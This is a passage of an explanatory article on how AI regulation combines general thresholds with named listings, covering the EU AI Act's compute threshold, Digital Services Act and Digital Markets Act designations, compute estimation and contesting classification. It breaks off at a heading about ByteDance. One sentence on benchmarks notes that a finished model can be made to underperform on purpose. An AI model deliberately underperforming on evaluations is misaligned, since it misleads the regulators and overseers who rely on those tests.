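# Hybrid designation in AI regulation: general thresholds combined with named listings

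## How a general threshold and a list of names work together

Under hybrid designation, a law covers everything that meets a general test, often a numerical threshold, and also lets an authority name individual models, services, companies or countries. Several laws that apply to advanced AI use this method, but they combine the test and the list of names in quite different ways.

Two European laws differ in whether crossing a threshold is enough to trigger extra duties. The EU's AI Act has a stricter tier for the most powerful AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model belongs in that tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The stricter duties then apply at once, without an official having to name the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts extra duties on online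 platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, but only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, has named the service in a formal decision. After OpenAI declared that ChatGPT had reached 45 million users, the Commission named it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI then had four months, until January 2027, to comply.

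### Terms and institutions

A *generic criterion* is a general test that defines a class, such as models trained with more than a certain number of operations, without naming its members. A *named listing* is the entry of a particular item on an official list. A *designation decision* is the formal act by which an authority names an item and so brings it under the rules. *Hybrid designation* combines a generic criterion with decisions about individual items.

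The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a one followed by 25 zeros. It refers to the total computation used to build a model, not the speed of the machines. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training a model takes an enormous number of these steps, which gradually adjust its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

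The Commission proposes EU laws, enforces some of them itself, and makes the designations under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many other systems. The definition, which Germany's Bundesnetzagentur quotes on its *General-purpose AI models* page, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A general-purpose model in the stricter tier is called a systemic-risk model. A scientific panel advises the AI Office and can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model that may belong in that tier.

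The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, without asking legislators to pass a new Act. A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission amends technical parts of an EU law, using powers that the Parliament and the Council of member governments gave it in that law.

### The errors of a threshold alone and of a list alone

The legal literature on rules largely explains why legislators would want both a general threshold and a list of names, though its examples are driving ages and speed limits. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) described a rule as a generalization that officials follow even where it fits the case badly. His example is a minimum driving age of sixteen. Its purpose is to let only responsible people drive, and age is a rough proxy for responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps some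 careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about reckless adults. An official who decided every case by the rule's purpose could avoid both errors, but the rule would then be only a rule of thumb.

Training compute is the same kind of proxy. A developer could spend 10^25 operations on a badly designed model and end up with nothing dangerous, while another with better methods could get an equally capable model out of far less. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble on the European Commission's website, calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and accepts that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. A number calculated at the end of training cannot take account of what users discover a year later. The threshold also becomes outdated, because the stricter tier is meant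 for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That standard rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

A list of names avoids the bad fit, at least in principle, because somebody has examined each item before naming it. But an item nobody has examined yet escapes the rules altogether, and examination takes time and money. Kaplow (1992) analysed this trade-off in economic terms in *Rules Versus Standards*. In his sense of the terms, lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, whereas an adjudicator supplies much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, and standards cost more to apply, both for the people who must guess what the law requires and for the adjudicator. He added that people are more likely to act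 as the law intends when they can find out at little expense how it applies to them.

On this view, a compute threshold takes a lot of work at the start, because officials have to work out how the number of training operations relates to danger before they can pick a figure. After that, it takes little work to apply. A developer can estimate a planned model's training compute before training begins, and can prepare for the duties or stay below the threshold. Giving an authority the power to name takes little work, but each name then requires an investigation, a written decision, and perhaps a court case.

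This counts more heavily against naming when there are more items to assess. Individual decisions would be unworkable for a law covering every car on the road, but the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act that only a handful of companies currently develop systemic-risk models. An authority with a competent staff could probably examine every serious candidate, so expense is a weaker objection than delay.

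The delay comes from what is being listed, not from lists as such. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how precise a legal command is from when lawmakers supply the detail. A list of names is about as precise as law can be, and officials can write it early or late. The US export rule on AI, which the government has since rescinded, listed favoured countries in its text from the start, which was easy because new countries seldom appear. But nobody can list an AI model before someone has decided to build it. A list of models is therefore always somewhat behind, and falls further behind the faster developers release new ones.

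A designation is also not quite the same as Kaplow's standard. A driver who misjudges what "reasonable care" means may learn of the mistake only when a court holds her liable. A company that the Commission names under the Digital Services Act learns its status before the extra obligations apply and has four months to prepare. The delay therefore does little harm to the company, but users go without the extra safeguards in the meantime.

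### Who gets to correct the threshold

A numerical threshold will inevitably fit some cases badly, so someone has to decide whether to correct it. Schauer compared two kinds of correction using a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign. The manager narrows the rule by admitting a well-behaved guide dog and widens it by turning away a customer with a bear or a pig. Widening seems the greater assertion of authority, and when a judge or a police officer does it, people can fairly ask who gave them the right. Schauer noted that this comparison assumes officials do more harm by wrongly using their power than by wrongly failing to use it, and someone more worried about dangerous animals than about managers overstepping their authority might disagree.

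He also asked how strongly readers of a law should presume that legislators meant to exclude whatever they did not include. Hybrid designation lets legislators answer this in advance. The AI Act expressly allows the Commission to name a model that the threshold misses, so a developer whose model used fewer than 10^25 operations cannot assume it is exempt. The Digital Services Act contains no equivalent power over smaller services, so a platform with 44 million users can rely on being below the threshold.

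Being able to rely on a general threshold has some value for developers, and a power to name individual models reduces that value. Kaplow's case for rules rests on people being able to determine their legal position easily. A developer who has stayed just under a compute threshold is less certain of its position if the Commission can still designate its model by name. A badly designed hybrid could combine the imprecision of a numerical threshold with the uncertainty of case-by-case judgement.

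Much depends on how tightly the law confines the power to name models. In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) argued for seeing rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers, and his article gives a simple example. A police officer who may ticket only drivers going above 55 miles per hour just has to measure their speed. If the same officer is told to "ensure safe driving", she decides for herself what safe driving is. When the Commission names a model below the AI Act's threshold, it has more discretion than the officer has in the first case and less than in the second. It must consider criteria in an annex to the Act, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. But the Act calls for an overall assessment and gives no formula for weighing the criteria, so the Commission keeps considerable room for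 judgement.

### What a name does in law

A listing is *constitutive* if the duties do not apply without it. It is *declaratory* if it records a status that the item already had by meeting the criterion. A driving licence is constitutive because even a skilled driver may not legally drive without one, whereas a birth certificate is declaratory because it records a birth that has already happened.

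For a model above 10^25 operations, listing under the AI Act is declaratory, meaning that it records a status the model already has because it meets the criterion. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that the model will meet it, and the Commission must ensure that an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models is published. A customer who does not find a model on the list therefore cannot conclude that the stricter duties do not apply. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the extra duties do not apply to a platform that is not listed, whatever its user numbers.

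The distinction also determines when a company can first be in breach. Suppose a company passes a threshold in March and the Commission names it in September. If the listing is constitutive, the company cannot have breached the extra duties during those six months. If it is declaratory, the company has owed those duties since March and may have been breaching them all along. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that breaches can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

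The two kinds of listing therefore differ in who has to act first. Under a declaratory listing, the company has to watch its own numbers and come forward, whereas a constitutive listing depends on the authority, and nothing happens if it is slow or short of staff. A declaratory system thus works better when the regulator is slow, provided that companies are honest and can measure the criterion themselves.

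A power to name can serve several purposes alongside a threshold. One is to confirm that an item already meets the criterion. Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission "shall" adopt a designation decision after consulting the member state where the company is established or taking account of information from that state's regulator. This wording leaves the Commission little choice once the user count is settled. The AI Act also has a confirming power. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* says the Commission can designate a model that met the requirements without anyone knowing it, or whose developer failed to notify. The first power is constitutive and the second is best read as declaratory, so knowing that a power confirms a threshold does not settle when the duties began.

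A naming power can also cover an item that falls below the threshold but that the authority considers just as important. The AI Act includes this power "to complement this system" of thresholds. If nothing else brings the item under the rules, the decision to name it has to be constitutive. Under the AI Act, whether anything else does can be disputed, because the underlying criterion is high-impact capability, and training with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption of it. A model trained with less compute could prove in testing to match the most advanced models, and it would then meet the criterion without any decision from the Commission. If the Commission named it, the company and the Commission might well disagree about whether the decision had created the duties or only recorded them.

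Finally, a naming power can *exempt from above*, by releasing an item that meets the threshold. A developer may argue to the Commission that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the criterion. This use of the power is mild for the company, but if the Commission is wrong, a dangerous model goes without the stricter duties and the public bears the harm.

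| Regime | Generic criterion | What the authority names | Effect of the listing | What the naming power does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Individual models | Declaratory above the threshold, constitutive below it | Confirms, reaches below and exempts |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Platforms and search engines | Constitutive | Confirms |
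| US control on model weights (rescinded) | Training compute, for unpublished weights only | Destination countries | Constitutive, but only of an exemption | Exempts |

Unlike the others, the US control named countries and no models. The Federal Register (2025) gives its effective date as 13 January 2025. The rule created an export classification number, the code by which US rules define a class of controlled goods, software or technology, for the weights of the most advanced models. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, explains that this classification excluded weights that a developer had made freely available to the public. Exporting controlled weights required a licence unless an exception applied. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains an exception for recipients in listed countries whose ultimate parent company was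 also headquartered in a listed country. Listing a country thus removed a restriction for those recipients, whereas listing a service in the EU adds duties.

The two EU laws differ in how far the Commission may depart from the threshold, most likely because of what each threshold measures. The Digital Services Act is aimed at services that reach a large part of the public, and a user count measures that almost directly. In November 2025 the Commission reviewed the 45 million threshold and found it well adapted to a changing market, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE. The Commission runs this system itself, which is a reason for some caution about its finding. The AI Act's drafters were worried about what a model can do, which compute measures less directly. The weaker the link between a threshold and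 the danger, the more often an authority will need to correct the result in individual cases, and the AI Act is the only one of the three regimes that allows correction in both directions.

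## The training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The legal test, in Article 51(1)(a) as reproduced by the European Commission, is whether the model has those capabilities, as assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but left both paragraphs unchanged.

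### From capabilities to a number

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this level can change. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

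A developer first checks whether its model is a general-purpose model. If it is, the developer adds up the training compute. If the total is above 10^25, the stricter duties apply, even while the developer argues that its model is an exception. If the total is 10^25 or less, those duties can still apply if the model meets the capability test or the Commission names it under Article 51(1)(b).

A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it performs as well as the best on the market therefore owes the stricter duties, but it does not have to notify the Commission. In the Commission's reading, the duty to notify arises only when a model passes the compute threshold or when somebody modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough, unless the Commission adds other triggers by delegated act. When it issued the guidelines, the Commission had also not yet specified which benchmarks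 show that a model is among the most advanced. The company could not easily work out its own legal status, and the Commission might never hear of the model. In practice, the compute threshold largely determines which models are regulated as systemic-risk models.

### The lower figure for general-purpose models

The Act gives no compute figure for the wider class of general-purpose models, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. A model probably belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission started from the model size given in the Act's preamble, according to which models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data should count as general-purpose. Training a model of that size typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

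An earlier draft set the figure at 10^22. According to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the Commission raised it tenfold in the final version and added the condition about what the model can generate. The Commission explained that several of the small models behind the draft figure came from universities and non-profit groups, and it did not consider these models representative of those the Act should cover.

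Compute and parameter count can rank models differently. Of the eight models that the Commission used to check its threshold, one has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters but exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

The Commission allows exceptions to its 10^23 FLOP threshold in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The 10^23 figure is only a guide to how the Commission interprets the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, and a developer whose model exceeds it bears the burden of showing that the model does not belong in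 the stricter tier.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticised this reliance on one-dimensional numbers as a significant move away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a technology works. The drafters originally built the Act around AI systems and the contexts in which people use them. They added separate rules for general-purpose models when models like those behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

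### What counts as training compute

For the 10^23 figure, a developer counts only the operations that directly change the model's weights. The 10^25 threshold requires a wider count, which the Act calls the cumulative amount of computation. The preamble mentions pre-training (the long first run on a very large body of data), fine-tuning (a shorter, later stage) and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that an AI model has produced). Under the Commission's general rule, a developer should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

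| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that directly changes the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
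| Training a parent model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation behind all 100, since it needed all of them to find the ten. But it can leave out the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission thinks may be indistinguishable from other public material. Read literally, this exemption lets a developer near the threshold reduce its total by publishing a synthetic dataset.

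Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended leaving the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data out of the total. They made the case in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They argued that such data remain useful for training other models, much like a dataset written by people, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced them. They acknowledged that the preamble expressly lists synthetic data generation. The Joint Research Centre reports that its pool of experts informed the guidelines, but on this point the Commission followed the preamble more closely.

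The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its pre-training run starts, even after release, as work on the same model. It expects the developer to monitor the model's total training compute throughout its life. A model that starts below 10^25 could therefore cross the threshold through later updates. This is rather hard to reconcile with the preamble, whose wording covers only work done "prior to deployment".

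### Estimating the total

Developers estimate the number of operations rather than counting each one, and they may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes two such methods.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve on average. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its model Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak speed of close to 10^15 operations a second. Erben and colleagues put the share typically achieved at between 20% and 60%. If Meta's chips averaged 40%, the cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 18 days.

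The architecture method works from the design of the model, so a developer can use it before buying or renting any chips. For many large language models the Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token and predict the next one. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

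Erben and colleagues applied both methods to 23 models with enough published information and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both estimates and that the regulator take the geometric mean, but the Commission requires only one estimate. With a 30% margin, a model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold.

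### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Two models from 2024 show how the approximation works, though both are now well behind the best models. The Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

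This is almost four times the threshold, so the presumption applies. Erben and colleagues got the same figure with the same formula. When they allowed for the extra computation needed to process very long texts, they got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% higher.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its network consists partly of many separate subnetworks, and only a few of them process any given token. DeepSeek reported 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

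6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is about a third of the threshold, so no presumption arises from pre-training alone. The result depends on which parameter count goes into the formula. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold and higher than Llama's total. The Commission offers the short formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, and otherwise asks for the number of operations per pass through the model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters. This is surely correct arithmetic, since idle parameters add no operations, but it gives the larger of these two models a far smaller compute total.

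DeepSeek later trained V3 further to reason through problems, producing a second model, DeepSeek-R1, but this does not change the outcome either. According to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, this later stage took about 20% of R1's total compute, which would bring the total to roughly 4.1 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Generating any private synthetic data would add to that total, but it would have to use more compute than all the other training combined for the model to exceed the threshold.

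### When another company modifies the model

The Act does not specify when a company that further trains someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model as if it had developed it. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 if it is any other general-purpose model.

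The Commission chose a proportion because further training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model. Under a single fixed figure, some changes would have brought obligations for people modifying large models but not for people modifying small ones.

The rule has some odd results for the largest models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without meeting the criterion, even though that much compute would raise the presumption for a new model. A company that did not know how much compute Meta had used would face a limit only about a quarter as high. The Commission could depart from the figure in such cases, because the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

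Most modifications use far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, adapted Llama 3.1 405B into Tülu 405B. One stage trained the model to give answers that a scoring model rated as more useful. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the compute the rule would require. It raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that techniques that use so little compute can considerably strengthen particular abilities, possibly including some that matter for systemic risk. The Commission accepted that few modifications would meet its criterion in 2025 and described the criterion as mainly intended for the future.

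A company that meets the criterion takes on different duties depending on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the company only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them, and have a copyright policy for that data. If it was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must meet the full set of stricter duties.

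Dividing the training between two companies does not seem to avoid the threshold. If a company started from DeepSeek-V3's weights and added 7 × 10^24 FLOP, it would become the developer of the resulting model and would have to count the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek had already used, for a total just above 10^25.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Counting training compute is useful only if it indicates what a model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre study, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of each model would then help to determine what its developer must do about the risks.

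Their main evidence is *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which the larger training runs clearly produced better predictions. The relationship is looser for practical tasks, where compute gives some indication of a model's average performance but does not reliably predict its performance on any single task. This matters for regulation because officials often worry about a particular ability, such as automated hacking, rather than average performance.

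Heim and Koessler also pointed to several practical advantages of using training compute. It is easy to estimate in advance, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can help check the figure without learning how the model works. Developers who use less compute to escape the rules generally end up with a weaker model. Because compute costs money, the threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

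Other measures would come closer to what legislators care about, but they are hard to use early. Benchmarks test a model's abilities directly, but they can't be run before the model exists, and developers can make a finished model underperform on purpose. The number of users is unknown before release. A threshold based on training cost would require regulators to decide which salaries and experiments to include, and to revise the figure as computing became cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. For regulators who want to know about a model before its developer trains it, there is currently no obviously better measure than training compute.

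*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capabilities are only an imperfect proxy for risk, and that compute is a step further removed. A weaker model that is misused may do more harm than a very capable one that its developer guards well. Heim and Koessler would agree, and they considered the AI Act mostly consistent with their idea of compute as a filter that picks out models for a closer look. But crossing the EU's threshold has heavier consequences, because the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

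### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised the use of compute thresholds in general in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Erben and colleagues summarise her argument, the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, and smaller models often outperform larger ones. A count of training operations also leaves out data quality and better training techniques, which often drive progress. She found no clear scientific justification for the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or for the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order. Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in the question, draws on her work in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* and adds that factors beyond capability affect a model's risk.

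Erben and colleagues conceded her point about smaller models, and they could only suggest that legislators had probably chosen 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time. Their main reply was that the threshold need not catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can name those it misses.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the Commission finds out about such models. If the threshold catches too many models, developers spend money and officials spend time on them, but somebody examines the models and can correct the mistake. A capable model below the threshold may never be examined, and its developer has no duty to report it. Hooker's objection is therefore much more serious for capable models below the threshold than for unimpressive ones above it.

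### Distillation, reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Developers now have several ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP without the improvements.

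*Distillation* trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", which gives the student some of the parent's abilities. Under the guidelines, the student's developer counts the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent, which is usually much larger. A student could therefore stay far below the threshold even if its parent is far above it.

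Training on synthetic data can give a small model a narrow skill for little extra compute. Researchers once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which further training on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, for only about 2% more compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63% with similar methods. But these gains were on one kind of problem, and small models still seemed less flexible than large ones across different subjects, so the results don't show that small models can match the best ones overall.

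*Reinforcement learning* lets a model try out answers and adjusts its weights according to how well they score. Its growth has already made one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations outdated. They wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Later training then accounted for about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which recommended counting, by default, all training that changes the weights. He and his co-authors admitted that a year earlier they would probably not have expected such a shift.

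Computation in reinforcement learning can also be easy to underestimate. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go entirely against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move during training. Learning from that move took only about 10^11 operations, some 540 times fewer. A formula based only on the examples a model learns from would miss almost all of this work, whereas the hardware method would include it. If language-model developers make more use of this kind of training, a careful count could put more models over the threshold, but a developer relying on the short formula might not notice.

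The guidelines have no comparable way to account for *run-time compute*, the computation a model uses when it responds to a user. OpenAI's o1 was an early model that worked through a problem at length before answering, and other systems generate many answers and pick the best. These techniques may let a model solve problems it otherwise could not, but they don't change its weights or add to its training compute. Erben and colleagues put run-time compute outside the scope of a threshold for developers because they expected the companies that build products on a model to use these techniques. That seems too simple, since OpenAI itself offered o1 to users with the longer reasoning built in. A capability test under Article 51(1)(a) could take the extra performance into account, but the compute presumption cannot.

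Together, these techniques make training compute a poor guide to whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability. It is better suited to finding the developers that are spending the most on new models. Erben and colleagues recommended using it this way, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and proposed raising the threshold to 10^26, partly because 10^25 now covers too many older models. Their proposal fits the Act's moving standard quite well, but the Commission would have to use other means to find more of the capable models trained with less compute.

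## Reporting a model and contesting the presumption

The AI Act relies on developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. The wording of this procedure closely follows the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on the largest digital companies. Companies have been contesting that law's numerical presumptions since 2023, with some success.

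### Notice before training begins

The two-week reporting period can start before the model exists. Developers plan large training runs and reserve the computing power in advance, so they usually know whether a model will cross the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts.

Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company should notify within two weeks of making that estimate. With only 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company would not have to notify unless further training would take the total past the threshold.

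A developer that accepts the classification can send a short notification. The Commission wants the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

Under Article 52(2), the developer may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Read literally, the provision covers only models that have high-impact capabilities but pose no systemic risk. Because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, the Commission also allows a developer to argue that its model lacks those capabilities and that the compute figure is misleading.

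For this argument, the Commission asks for whatever the developer knows about the model's abilities, including benchmark results. The results can be forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, the number of training examples, how the developer selected and processed the data, the tools the model is likely to use and how much text it can handle at once. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

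It is much harder to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, because the Commission does not accept safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, as a reason to release a developer from the stricter tier. The filters count only towards the developer's duty to reduce the risks. This seems right, since a developer released from the tier would no longer owe that duty and could remove the filters. But the argument then works only for a model that matches the most capable ones and would pose no large-scale danger even without safeguards, and it is difficult to think of a realistic example.

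### Duties while the argument is pending

The stricter duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and the developer must carry them out even while it contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. Otherwise they continue.

Article 52, as the European Commission reproduces it, sets no deadline for the Commission to answer the developer's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission gives reasons for its decision whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

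A developer that notifies at the planning stage may be better off. Its model has not yet met the condition, so on the Commission's reading the duties should begin only when the running total passes 10^25. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments before then, the duties never apply. But that early, the developer has only forecasts as evidence. Under Article 52(2), it presents its arguments with the notification, and neither the Act nor the guidelines provide a procedure for adding measured results after training. The Act gives a right to request reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). A developer whose finished model performs worse than it forecast has no express right to reopen the question.

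Acceptance is also conditional. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under its separate power to name models the threshold misses. Developers often keep training their models after release, so an acceptance may not last long.

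### Developers that do not notify

Under Article 52(1), the Commission can designate a model that its developer has not reported. Under the guidelines, the developer's duties begin when the model meets the condition, so not reporting the model does not postpone them. The Commission can also fine the developer for failing to notify.

The developer also seems to lose its chance to contest the presumption. It can present arguments only with a notification, and the right to reassessment does not cover designations under Article 52(1). EU law generally requires a hearing before a decision against a company, so the Commission would presumably still have to hear the developer before designating the model. The Act contains no special procedure for this.

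All of this depends on the Commission learning that a model has crossed the threshold. According to the European Commission, its AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model for testing and, if necessary, have a developer withdraw the model from the market. These powers are most useful once officials suspect a problem. The leading AI companies could hardly hide a new flagship model, but a little-known company with a model just above the threshold might go unnoticed for some time, and might not realise that its model had crossed it.

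### The Digital Markets Act's thresholds

The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach consumers. It applies to "core platform services", which include social networks, search engines, browsers and messaging services. A gatekeeper must satisfy three requirements, and the law presumes each of them from numbers:

| Requirement | Presumed if |
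|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states |
| The service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers | It had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
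| The company's position is entrenched and durable | The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

A company above these thresholds may argue that it "exceptionally" does not satisfy the requirements. The Commission can reject the arguments at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do, it can open a longer inquiry, called a market investigation.

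In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies as gatekeepers for 22 services, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *A game of hide and seek*. Seven other services met the thresholds but were not designated. The Commission immediately accepted the arguments against designating Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's browser. Samsung had no designated services, so it did not become a gatekeeper, according to a Commission announcement reproduced in VLAIO's *Digital Markets Act*.

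The decisions on Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising took longer. The Commission opened four market investigations on 5 September 2023, heard from interested parties and consulted an advisory committee. In February 2024 it decided not to designate any of the four services but said it would keep monitoring them, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services*.

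"Exceptionally" has therefore not meant "almost never". The Digital Markets Act's preamble allows the Commission to compare a service's importance with the overall scale of activity in its category. This probably helped Bing, which is far smaller than Google Search, one of the designated services listed by the Library of Congress (2023). A developer whose model is just above the AI Act's threshold would similarly argue that the model is well behind the leaders.

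### What ByteDance had to prove

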